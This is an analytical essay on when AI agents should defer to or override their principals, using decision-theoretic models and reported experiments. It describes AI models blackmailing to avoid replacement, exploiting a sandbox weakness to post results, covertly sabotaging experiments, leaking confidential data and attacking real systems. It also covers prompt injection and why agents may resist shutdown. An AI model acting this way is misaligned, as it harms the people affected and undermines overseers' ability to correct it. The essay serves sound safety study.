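If an action's true value is −1 and agents estimate it with normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about half. A real example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a couple of dozen wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and only one had to think it was a good idea.

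The agents can reduce the problem by sharing their evidence. If they can't communicate, each can ask what the step would be worth if it were the most optimistic agent, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. Bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated the most. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, or above 1 when there are four.

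*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, objects to this argument on the grounds that the curse does not afflict all agents. This is a fair point, and it fits with Bostrom and colleagues' view that sufficiently rational agents can adjust for their position, but it doesn't help with agents that fail to adjust. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, the historical record does not clearly support more conformity. Perhaps the world does need people who act when everybody else hesitates. But many people who did so in the past had nobody's instructions to follow, whereas the agents in the cold store have an owner who told them not to sell.

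The 23% risk of a needless sale assumes independent errors. If five copies of one AI model read the same misleading page, they may all make the same mistake, so the risk is lower. For the same reason, their agreement is much weaker evidence of a breakdown than the agreement of five people who checked separately.

### Planted facts and planted commands

Guide dogs show that an agent can sometimes act safely on information its principal lacks. A trained dog refuses to step into the road if a car is coming, even when its handler tells it to go forward. In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) wants AI systems to have a similar ability and describes a five-step model that she developed with Peter Stone. The system tracks its standing goals, such as the handler's safety. It infers what the handler currently wants and how he plans to get it, then checks whether the plan conflicts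 with those goals. If there is a conflict, the system can suggest another plan, ask for clarification or, if necessary, override the command.

None of the five steps is a separate check on whether the car is real. A guide dog hardly needs that check, because it perceives the car directly and nobody would gain by faking a car. But an AI agent learns about much of the world from text strangers wrote.

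Prompt injection exploits this. Somebody plants text in a web page, an email or a file so that an AI agent will treat it as a command from its principal or as a fact. Suppose the agent in the cold store looks up how long the goods will keep. The page might contain a planted claim that the owner has lifted her ban, or a forged manufacturer's notice that all compressors of this type have failed.

Ranking the sources of instructions helps the agent handle the planted command. A web page isn't in OpenAI's ranking of platform, developer and user, so text on it can't give the agent permission to sell, even if the text is presented as the owner's.

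But a ranking doesn't help with the forged notice, which contains no command. The notice raises the agent's estimate of $p$, and the agent works out for itself that it should sell. The agent can't ignore all documents, because the owner wants it to learn from them. It has to estimate how likely it would be to find such a notice if the compressor were fine. That may be quite likely if anybody can edit the page and a buyer stands to make 40. The agent should then look for evidence that the notice's writer could not also have produced, such as a temperature reading.

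An agent can also be too suspicious. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, one Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge described its task as an attack on the training process, though the task was genuine in the scenario. An agent that dismisses unwelcome instructions as forgeries may disobey real ones.

A document can mislead an agent even when nobody intended it to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for long periods. The company told it to post the results of a test only to Slack, the internal messaging system. The test was a public benchmark whose rules tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox meant to keep it away from outside systems, then posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other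 entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

No new information justified posting the results. The benchmark's rules covered how entrants in general should submit results, but OpenAI had told this model to do something else. The mistake seems closest to a misread instruction, since the model gave a general rule priority over a specific order. It may also have lost track of the order, as OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If so, posting the results was an error rather than an override. But the blocked connection was a sign that OpenAI did not want the model to reach outside systems. Earlier models had given up at that point, while this one treated the block as an obstacle, probably in part because it was trying to finish the task.

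### Experiments in which agents turned on their principals

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments that people often cite as evidence of AI agents defying the people they work for. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company tested 16 models from several developers in simulated workplaces. *When AI Agents Turn Rogue* (Wolf, 2025) describes one scenario in which Claude Opus 4 was assigned to promote American industrial competitiveness while monitoring a fictional company's emails. In the blackmail test, a model read internal emails showing that it was about to be replaced and that the person behind the decision was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

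The information was true within the scenario, but the person who had decided on the replacement already knew about it. A conflicting aim drove the blackmail, and the affair only gave the model something to threaten him with. It had no bearing on whether the model's instructions still served the company. The researchers had also deliberately left the models with little choice except to fail or do harm, and Nolan reports that they expected real deployments to offer other options. The rates therefore show what these models would do when they had few alternatives, and don't estimate how often they would blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

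According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. The training method made a large difference. In one experiment, training on examples of a model behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the model's reasoning about its values, the rate fell to 3%. Training on conversations in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma worked equally well, although these conversations were much less like the test.

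A model with a perfect test score may still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios of this kind, but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Lynch and colleagues report that when researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

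Lynch and colleagues also tried newer models in new scenarios. In one, a model working as a research agent objected to an experiment on another AI system, and the project lead told it the decision was final. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Other models mostly told the team when they interfered. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, interfered openly in 13 of 20 runs. The models that interfered were acting on a conflicting aim and had no new information to offer the project lead, who had already heard and rejected the objection.

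In another scenario, a founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money they would get back. In one run, the model sent the notice and then found records showing that the founder had subtracted $35,000 that went to his own account. It told the company's lawyer and, after the founder ordered it to stop, warned the investors. The discovery changed what the model did, but the founder already knew about the payment. The model had learned that its principal was probably dishonest, which is different from learning that he would want something else if he knew the facts. It was now acting for the investors and against him. Under the published rules of both OpenAI and Anthropic, a model in this position should refuse or raise concerns, not act on its own. The same model also erred in the opposite direction, tampering with company records on the founder's behalf in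 13 of 20 runs.

A third scenario involved weaker evidence. Claude Opus 4.5, working inside a fictional version of Anthropic, believed the company was about to publish a misleading safety result. It told the leadership, who said they had looked into it and were confident in the result, and the model accepted their decision. Then the head of evaluations resigned and a folder of older results disappeared, which prompted the model to try to email confidential details to outside auditors. But people resign and folders disappear for ordinary reasons, so neither event should have changed the model's estimate much. Such attempts were rare across the 13 models tested. Claude Opus 4.7 sent or posted confidential information outside the company in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

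Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would make models misbehave and refined them against particular models. Their figures are therefore better evidence that these failures can happen than of how common they are or which developer's models are safest.

### Evidence that agents explained away

Agents can also give new information too little weight. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with the company that ran the tests, the models did have internet access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

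Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, so the best explanation seems to be that the model misread its instructions and took an order to attack a simulated target as covering whatever it could reach.

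Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious software package to a public registry. Early on, it noted that this would be a real attack if it were on the real internet. It then decided that it was in a simulation after all, because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the sites' security certificates and because the year on the computers was 2026. But a model whose training ended before 2026 would find that date just as odd on the real internet, so the date should not have made a simulation seem more likely. The model uploaded the package, which ran on 15 real systems. It never reconsidered whether the internet was real, even when automated scanners began to install the package. The attack resulted from false information from the principal and the model's poor test of the evidence against that information.

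An internal research model did better, but only after it had scanned about 9,000 targets and broken into one company's application. It then noticed that the computer it had reached had no connection with the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Stopping was hardly an override, since Anthropic had never meant it to attack real companies. The new information showed that continuing would no longer be what its principal had asked for.

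Anthropic thinks the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. A wider search later found a fourth incident, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic has also stopped relying on the model to notice when it unexpectedly gains internet access during a test. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects this, blocks the model's next action, ends the task and alerts a person.

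## Comparing the value of obeying and departing

Once the agent has tested its evidence and settled on a value for $p$, it can work out what each option is worth to the owner. If it can reach her, it can keep to the ban, sell without asking, or propose the sale and do whatever she decides. Proposing the sale seems the obvious choice if she knows more than the agent does, and a simple model shows when it is the right one.

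### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI system would let a person switch it off. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes to do and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth $U$ to her, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

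The same game describes an override if the robot's "off" stands for keeping to the instruction. $U$ is then the value of the override compared with compliance. Suppose the principal knows $U$ and decides rationally, so that she approves the override when $U$ is positive and refuses it when $U$ is negative. Deferring to her is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$. Without asking, the agent can get $E[U]$ by overriding or 0 by complying, whichever is larger. The gain from deferring is therefore

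$$\Delta = E[\max(U,0)] - \max(E[U],0)$$

This gain is never negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both $U$ and 0, so its average can't be smaller than that of the agent's better option. The gain is above zero whenever the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, even if it is very confident about which. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value.

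In the cold store, selling instead of holding gains the owner 60 if the refrigeration has failed and loses her 40 if it hasn't. Suppose she can find out which, perhaps from a remote temperature readout that the agent can't see. Then $E[\max(U,0)] = 60p$ and $E[U] = 100p - 40$, so

$$\Delta = \begin{cases} 60p & \text{if } p \le 0.4 \\ 40(1-p) & \text{if } p > 0.4 \end{cases}$$

After one alarm, $p$ is 0.28 and an agent acting alone would hold the goods. Deferring to her is worth 16.8 more than holding, because there is a 28% chance that she will approve a sale that saves 60. After two alarms, $p$ is 0.88 and an agent acting alone would sell. Deferring is then worth only 4.8 more than selling, because there is a 12% chance that she will stop a sale that would have cost her 40. The gain from deferring is largest, at 24, when $p$ is 0.4 and holding and selling have the same expected value.

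All of this gain comes from the link between her answer and $U$. If she answered by tossing a coin, proposing the sale at $p = 0.88$ would be worth 24, half of what selling outright is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly argue that a robot has reason to let somebody who knows what she wants shut it down, but no reason to leave itself open to a random shutdown, such as one caused by lightning.

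The robot in the game is unsure about the human's preferences, while the agent in the cold store is mainly unsure about a compressor. The algebra is the same, but it assumes that the principal knows $U$, which is much more plausible when the uncertainty is about her preferences than when it is about her machinery. An owner with no readout knows only what the agent tells her about the compressor, although she still knows about her insurance and her customers.

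The game also assumes that asking has no downside and that the agent is trying to do what is best for her. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that building an agent with that aim is a difficult open problem. *The Veto Variable* (2026) covers the opposite case, in which an agent treats its goal as settled and human intervention as interference. For such an agent, a possible veto is only a downside, so the argument for deferring does not apply.

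### When the owner makes mistakes

Suppose the owner answers wrongly with probability $e$, whether or not the refrigeration has failed. Deferring is then worth $60p(1-e) - 40(1-p)e$. If $e = 0.1$ and $p = 0.88$, deferring is worth about 47, while selling without asking is worth 48. Deferring would be worth 4.8 more than selling if she never erred, but it is now worth about 1 less, so by its own calculation the agent does better by selling without asking.

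| $p$ | Best course without asking, compared with holding | Gain from asking if she never errs | Gain from asking if she errs 10% of the time | Error rate that wipes out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Hold (0) | 6.0 | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.28 | Hold (0) | 16.8 | 12.2 | 37% |
| 0.40 | Either (0) | 24.0 | 19.2 | 50% |
| 0.70 | Sell (+30) | 12.0 | 6.6 | 22% |
| 0.88 | Sell (+48) | 4.8 | −1.0 | 8% |
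| 0.99 | Sell (+59) | 0.4 | −5.6 | 0.7% |

At $p = 0.99$, even an owner who is right 99 times in 100 isn't reliable enough to be worth asking. But an owner's unreliability doesn't always justify an override. At $p = 0.1$, an agent that doesn't trust her answer should follow her original instruction and leave the goods alone.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a more vivid example, a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler a big red off switch, because its job is clear and the toddler is unlikely to know when the driving has gone wrong.

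Adults tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a "noisily rational" human, who approves an action of value $U$ with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)}$$

When $\beta$ is close to 0, she is almost perfectly rational, and when it is very large, her answers are almost random. In the cold store, with a $\beta$ of 20, she refuses about 5% of the sales that would rescue the goods and approves about 12% of the needless ones. Deferring to her at $p = 0.88$ is then worth about 1.7 more than selling outright. With a $\beta$ of 30, the two error rates are 12% and 21%, and deferring is worth about 2.5 less than selling outright.

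If the agent's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

$C$ is the event that the principal corrects the agent by deciding against what it would have done alone. The first part is the value her corrections add because they aren't random, and the second is the value that would be lost if they were. The first part depends on the agent's uncertainty, $\sigma^2$, and on how sharply her approval responds to the value of the action, $\pi'(U)$. If the agent has no uncertainty left, the first part disappears, and the agent will defer only to somebody who never errs. An agent that has learned all it can about its principal may end up in that position. Researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference.

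In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Adding more uncertainty made it readier to defer but less valuable to the human, and its value fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from. An agent that can't tell a good sale from a bad one can't give an owner sensible proposals.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) rebuild the game so that the robot learns the human's preferences from her choices. They again find that the robot always defers to a rational human. When her rationality is limited, the robot stays under her supervision only if it represents its uncertainty about what she wants, which a system that outputs a single best guess does not do.

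A sensible person can also look unreliable when she can't rank two options. Say the owner has promised the crates to an old friend, and she can't rank keeping the promise against saving 60. If the agent insists on a yes or no, she may answer one way on Monday and the other on Thursday. An agent that expects consistent preferences will treat the change as an error and may defer to her less. Letting her answer "I can't say" would avoid this mistake.

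### Learning what she wants from her orders

Milli and colleagues study a long series of orders, whereas the off-switch game has only one proposal and one answer. At each step, the human orders the robot to take one of several actions, and the robot either obeys or picks another. An action's reward is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the human cares about it. She knows the weights and the robot does not, but it can estimate them from her orders. She is noisily rational, which means she usually orders a good action but sometimes a poor one.

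Milli and colleagues define a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it can expect from not simply following orders. A blindly obedient robot has an advantage of zero by definition. A robot that applies Bayes' rule with an accurate model of the human does at least as well as the obedient robot on average, and it will obey every order only if she never errs. A long record of her orders shows what she cares about, so the robot can eventually tell which orders are mistakes. In the limit, it follows an order only when that order is the best action available.

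In the simulations, the robot had ten actions and ten features to consider. Instead of full Bayesian updating, it used a simpler method, choosing the feature weights that made the human's past orders most probable. If any robot that infers her preferences would obey her first order, this one does too. It became less obedient and more valuable as it learned. When the human was more erratic, the robot could eventually gain more by departing from her orders, but this took longer because her orders taught it less. Unlike the theoretically optimal method, this one leads to the same actions even if the robot misjudges how erratic she is.

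Something similar applies to a standing instruction, because the owner's ban is evidence about what a sale is worth to her. Suppose $p$ is 0.7 and the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that she has the insurance that pays 80 for spoiled goods. Selling gains her 30 on average if she isn't insured and loses her 26 if she is. Without treating the ban as evidence, the agent would expect a sale to gain $0.6 \times 30 - 0.4 \times 26 = 7.6$. Now suppose an insured owner is twice as likely to impose a flat ban as an uninsured one. Then the ban raises the chance that she is insured to 57%, and the agent should expect a sale to lose her 2. The agent should therefore hold the goods, even though the compressor has probably failed and nobody has mentioned insurance.

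An agent that has never thought of insurance can't make this inference. It will expect to gain 30 from the sale and may conclude that the ban was careless. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed features from the robot's model. If the human cares about something the robot can't represent, some of her orders look like mistakes to the robot, so it disobeys more than it should. It could then do worse than a robot that followed every order.

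Extra features did much less harm. A robot whose model included features the human didn't care about was more obedient than it needed to be, but it eventually learned the right weights and reached the full advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features. For the agent in the cold store, that means assigning some probability to the ban having reasons it hasn't identified.

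They also propose a check in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and works out, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order were its only evidence of what she wants. A robot with an adequate model of her would nearly always have obeyed. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing some feature, and it should keep obeying from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than a robot without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

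These results apply less directly to stale instructions, because the human in the model knows the current situation when she gives each order. The robot gains only by correcting her mistakes, not by using information she lacks. An agent with new information has a further reason to depart from an old order, but it still needs a model that includes what its principal cares about.

### When the agent's model is wrong

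The robot in the off-switch game doesn't know what the human wants, but it judges its own uncertainty accurately. Carey (2017) drops that assumption in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. The off-switch game is based on CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), in which a system tries to maximise a reward that only the human knows.

In Carey's example, a system can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In 90% of cases, the programmers have written the system's reward function correctly. In the other 10%, they have made a sign error, so the function assigns +54 to the bad outcome, and the system doesn't account for the possibility of such an error.

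The faulty system always takes the risky option because its estimated payoff is either 2 or 54, and both are greater than 1. In 5% of cases, the system has the fault and the human's preferences make the outcome bad. Those cases lower her average payoff by 2.5, and all the others can add at most 1.45, so she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

Adding an off switch makes no difference here. When she tells the faulty system to stop, it may well learn something about her preferences, but it still prefers to continue, whatever they are. Similarly, suppose the agent in the cold store example has misheard the buyer's offer as 160. If the owner truthfully replies that the refrigeration is fine, the agent learns that the goods are worth 100, but it will still prefer to sell because her reply doesn't correct its mistake about the price.

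Carey then makes the system obey shutdown orders automatically. The human can now order the safe option and shut the system down if it does anything else, which gives her 0.9 on average. The problem returns if the system can avoid reaching the point where she could stop it, because the faulty version will expect to gain by doing so.

Carey also finds a gap in the ten-order check. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a better action from a worse one and always performs the worse one. When the human orders the better action, the robot counts the order as one it predicted correctly. It passes the check with a perfect score and then keeps performing the worse action indefinitely. If the better action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every order to shut down.

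Carey's example shows that an agent's uncertainty protects the principal only against mistakes that the agent thinks it might be making. It doesn't show how often a real system would behave like the one in the example, because the sign error is an extreme fault and Carey picked payoffs that make it decisive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had left the problem of agents with wrong models for future work. Carey and Everitt later found a set of conditions that together ensure a system of this kind shuts down when it should. These include that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. The second condition will often fail when an owner and an agent are communicating by telephone.

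### Answers that would not change the agent's mind

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, discusses an example from Stuart Russell. An AI assistant called Rob has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice has a 60% chance of approving, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

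If Rob is more confident, with values from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking gains so little that, by Neth's calculation, Rob should book without asking if Alice's answer fails to reflect her preferences more than about 1.2% of the time. Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying or fooling herself. For any error rate above zero, however small, there is some level of confidence at which Rob should book without asking.

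Hearing Alice's opinion can't hurt Rob's decision. The possible loss comes from having to follow it. In the cold store, suppose $p$ is 0.88, the owner errs one time in ten, and she refuses the sale. Her refusal is evidence that the refrigeration works, and Bayes' rule lowers $p$ to

$$\frac{0.88 \times 0.1}{0.88 \times 0.1 + 0.12 \times 0.9} \approx 0.45$$

That is still above 0.4. An agent free to choose after hearing her refusal would sell anyway, with an expected gain of about 4.9. Deferring gives up that gain in the roughly 20% of cases in which she refuses, which accounts for the loss of about 1. If her error rate were below 8%, a refusal would bring $p$ under 0.4, and the agent would agree with her. In this model, then, an agent that would otherwise override gains from deferring only when a refusal would change its mind. An owner who wants the last word is asking the agent to defer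 even when it still disagrees after she refuses.

Neth also questions whether an agent would always want the information. The theorem that free information is never harmful assumes that the agent maximises expected value and is certain to revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Both assumptions can fail. Exact Bayesian updating takes so much computation that real systems can probably only approximate it, and an agent that doubts its own updating can sometimes rationally turn down free evidence.

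Some decision rules also give extra weight to the worst outcomes. An agent that considers only the worst outcome would sell without asking. Selling leaves the owner with 60 for certain, but if the agent asks, she might wrongly tell it to hold, and the goods might spoil and leave her with nothing. The agent would sell even at $p = 0.28$, where asking an owner who errs one time in ten would leave her with about 84 on average. Few people would want an agent this timid, but they might well want one that is somewhat careful about disasters. Neth's argument implies that designers can't add that caution and assume the agent will still defer.

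An agent arguably should ignore unreliable answers, since nobody wants the toddler to stop the car, and Neth grants that Rob is behaving rationally by its own estimates. But designers turned to uncertain agents because they could not specify exactly what people want, and the right starting beliefs about what people want are presumably just as hard to specify. If deference depends on those beliefs, the original difficulty remains. This is a good argument against Neth's target, the claim that such agents are guaranteed to defer. It doesn't establish how often they would fail to defer in practice, though Neth sees no reason to think that failure would be rare.

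### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original off-switch game, the human knows everything that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) gives each side private information. Even though the human is still perfectly rational and the two sides have identical interests, the robot sometimes does best by bypassing her.

In their main example, a user wants to delete some files with an AI assistant's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant writes some code, which works either with the old version only ("legacy") or with the new version only ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

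| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks before running the code, but can't tell her which kind it is. On version 1.0, running it is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, running it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The average payoff over the four combinations is $(0 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

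The assistant can do better by running legacy code at once and asking only when the code is modern. Her answers stay the same, but she no longer blocks legacy code on version 1.0, where it would have worked. The average rises to $(3 + 0 - 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75$, the best the two can do without talking. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, it could ask every time, and she would approve only the two good combinations, which would raise the average to 2.

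An owner who receives only the message "May I sell?" is in much the same position as this user. She knows about her insurance but not about the alarms, so she may refuse a sale she would have approved had she known about both. The agent can largely solve this by sending her the evidence with the question. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without any loss. The same is true if the owner already knows everything relevant that the agent knows.

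An agent that can tell the human part of what it has observed may defer less than one that can tell her nothing. In an example from the longer version, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent makes one of three observations, two of them rare. If it can't communicate, its best policy is always to defer, for an average payoff of 7.5. If it can send one of two messages, it does best to defer only on the rare observations, using the message to tell her which one it has made, and to act alone on the common one. This raises the payoff to 9.75. The rare observations can be made arbitrarily rare, so the agent may go from always deferring to almost never deferring. With a third message, it can tell her exactly what it observed, and its best policy is again always to defer, for a payoff of 10.25.

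Telling the human more can have the same effect. In a variant of the file example, her system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If she sees only the first digit, the assistant's best policy is to ask every time. If she sees the full number, its best policy is to ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 1.33.

These agents defer less because doing so gets the human a better result, which makes it hard to say what is wrong with their behaviour. Garber and colleagues answer that a payoff table may leave out things the human cares about, such as being asked. They also admit that they don't know how common such cases are outside their examples, and that real people may not work out what an agent's question implies. When they model a human who doesn't, giving her more information can make the results worse, so the agent may have a reason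 to keep her less informed. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which studies when an AI system should call on limited human oversight, considers the finding directly relevant wherever a system is more capable than its overseers.

### Numbers that the agent supplies itself

In the models, deferring is generally more attractive when the principal knows more, when she makes fewer mistakes, and when the agent is less sure of its own view. Garber and colleagues' examples show that a more knowledgeable principal does not always make deferring more attractive. An agent that uses such a model has to estimate all three quantities itself, and may do so badly.

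Suppose the agent puts $p$ at 0.88 and the owner's error rate at 10%, so it expects selling without asking to gain her about 1 more than asking would. If the second alarm only repeated the reading from the first alarm's thermometer, $p$ is really 0.28. Selling then loses her 12 on average, while asking would have gained her 12, a difference of 24. Because this is about 24 times what she loses from a needless question, the agent should ask if it thinks there is more than about a 4% chance that the two alarms share a thermometer.

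Her error rate is no easier to estimate. Suppose the agent has put 100 proposals to her and thinks she got ten wrong. If in five of those cases she had good reasons that she never mentioned, her real error rate is 5%, which is low enough to make asking worthwhile at $p = 0.88$. An agent that counts every disagreement as her mistake will trust her less each time she disagrees because she knows something it doesn't.

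Repeating the calculation won't reveal either error, because the agent would use the same numbers. A principal who doesn't want deference to depend on those numbers has to secure it another way. Carey suggests a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks deference above success at the task, so that no expected gain from the task can outweigh it.

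## Limits that corrigibility places on overrides

An agent that calculates whether to defer has to trust its own calculation, and some theorists don't want its willingness to accept correction to depend on that trust. Suppose the owner calls in the middle of a sale and tells the agent to stop. These theorists think it should stop even if it still puts $p$ at 0.88 and thinks she is wrong, because the mistake may lie in whatever produced the 0.88.

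### A flaw in the method

Soares and colleagues argue that making an agent uncertain about its goal, so that it stays open to learning more, does not let programmers correct how the agent works out what it should do. That may be the correction they most need to make. In the paper's deliberately simple example, programmers tell an agent to maximise the internal satisfaction of all humans, assuming that if it does something alarming, they can tell it how dissatisfied they are. The agent is unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it wants evidence on that point. But it would still resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

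The agent in the cold store could have a similar flaw. Suppose it takes "what the owner wants" to mean "whatever makes her the most money". It may be quite uncertain about prices and compressors and ask her about both, but if she says she has promised the goods to a friend, it will treat the promise as a bad trade.

How much she loses from such a flaw depends on whether she can still correct the agent afterwards. Let $q$ be the probability that the agent's method is flawed. Suppose a sale against her wishes loses her 40 if the method is flawed and otherwise gains her 48, the expected gain at $p = 0.88$. A single sale is then worth the risk if $q$ is below about 55%. Now suppose that the agent has to put itself beyond her control to make the sale, perhaps by changing the locks, and that new goods arrive every week. If its method is flawed, she will lose 40 a week, or 2,000 over 50 weeks. The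 possible gain is still 48, so the sale is worth the risk only if $q$ is below about 2.3%, and the agent has to estimate $q$ using the method that may be flawed.

This is a good reason to restrict resistance to correction much more tightly than disobedience, but it is hard to build an agent that respects the restriction. Soares and colleagues doubt that penalties for deception or for blocking the off switch would be enough, since an agent that gains by misleading people will look for ways to do it that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that has no reason to resist correction.

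### Compensating the agent for stopping

Soares and colleagues try to build such an agent for one simple correction, a shutdown button. The agent has an ordinary goal and a second goal, shutting down, which applies if somebody presses the button. If the agent values shutting down too little, it has a reason to keep people away from the button, but if it values it too much, it has a reason to get them to press it, even by doing something harmful to alarm them.

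A technique called utility indifference, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, tries to balance the two:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}; a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}; a_1]$$

Here $a_1$ is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The term $f(a_1)$ compensates it for what it would have expected to achieve without the interruption. It is as if the owner promised to credit the agent with its expected commission whenever she called off a sale. The agent would stop when she told it to, and it would give up nothing to make her more or less likely to call off the sale.

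But it also wouldn't give up anything to keep the telephone working. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, an agent that writes the software for a building site's heavy machinery won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown order. The compensation also rewards manipulation. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the toss is worth 5. The agent can build an arm that presses the agent's button if the coin lands tails. The button now stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the formula values the toss at 10. An agent in the cold store with this kind of goal would arrange for the owner to call off every sale that was going badly.

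Soares and colleagues left the problem of corrigibility unsolved in 2015. They had trouble even defining shutdown, since an agent that stops abruptly while operating a crane may injure someone.

### Fully updated deference

An agent that defers in order to learn may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. This problem, called fully updated deference, develops in six steps.

1. The agent is unsure what the principal wants and treats her orders and objections as evidence about it.
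2. It defers, because her decision is likely to be better than its own best guess.
3. Her answers reduce its uncertainty, so the gain from deferring shrinks.
4. Eventually, it expects that any further evidence will cost more than it is worth. It may still have doubts, but it averages over them and acts on the average, just as it would with a fixed goal.
5. If that goal isn't what she wants, she will object. The agent has already allowed for everything it thinks her objection could teach it, so she is now only in the way.
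6. A capable agent can see this coming. It therefore has a reason to avoid correction today, while it is still uncertain, so that it will be there to act on what it learns later.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the last step with an AI that has three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which makes the first theory look wrong. If the AI picks one of the other two theories, or splits its resources between them, it can expect half of the best possible result. Letting people switch it off and pursue their goals themselves is better if their efforts would achieve more than half of the best result, by the standard the AI would eventually reach. With 100 equally likely theories, those efforts would need to achieve only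 more than 1%, so deferring looks very attractive.

However, the AI can also refuse to let anyone switch it off, keep asking questions until it knows which theory is right, and then act on that theory. This gives it nearly the best possible result, so it beats deferring even if people's own efforts would be worth 80%. The AI sincerely wants to know the answers, but learning them doesn't help people, because they never wanted a world full of office supplies.

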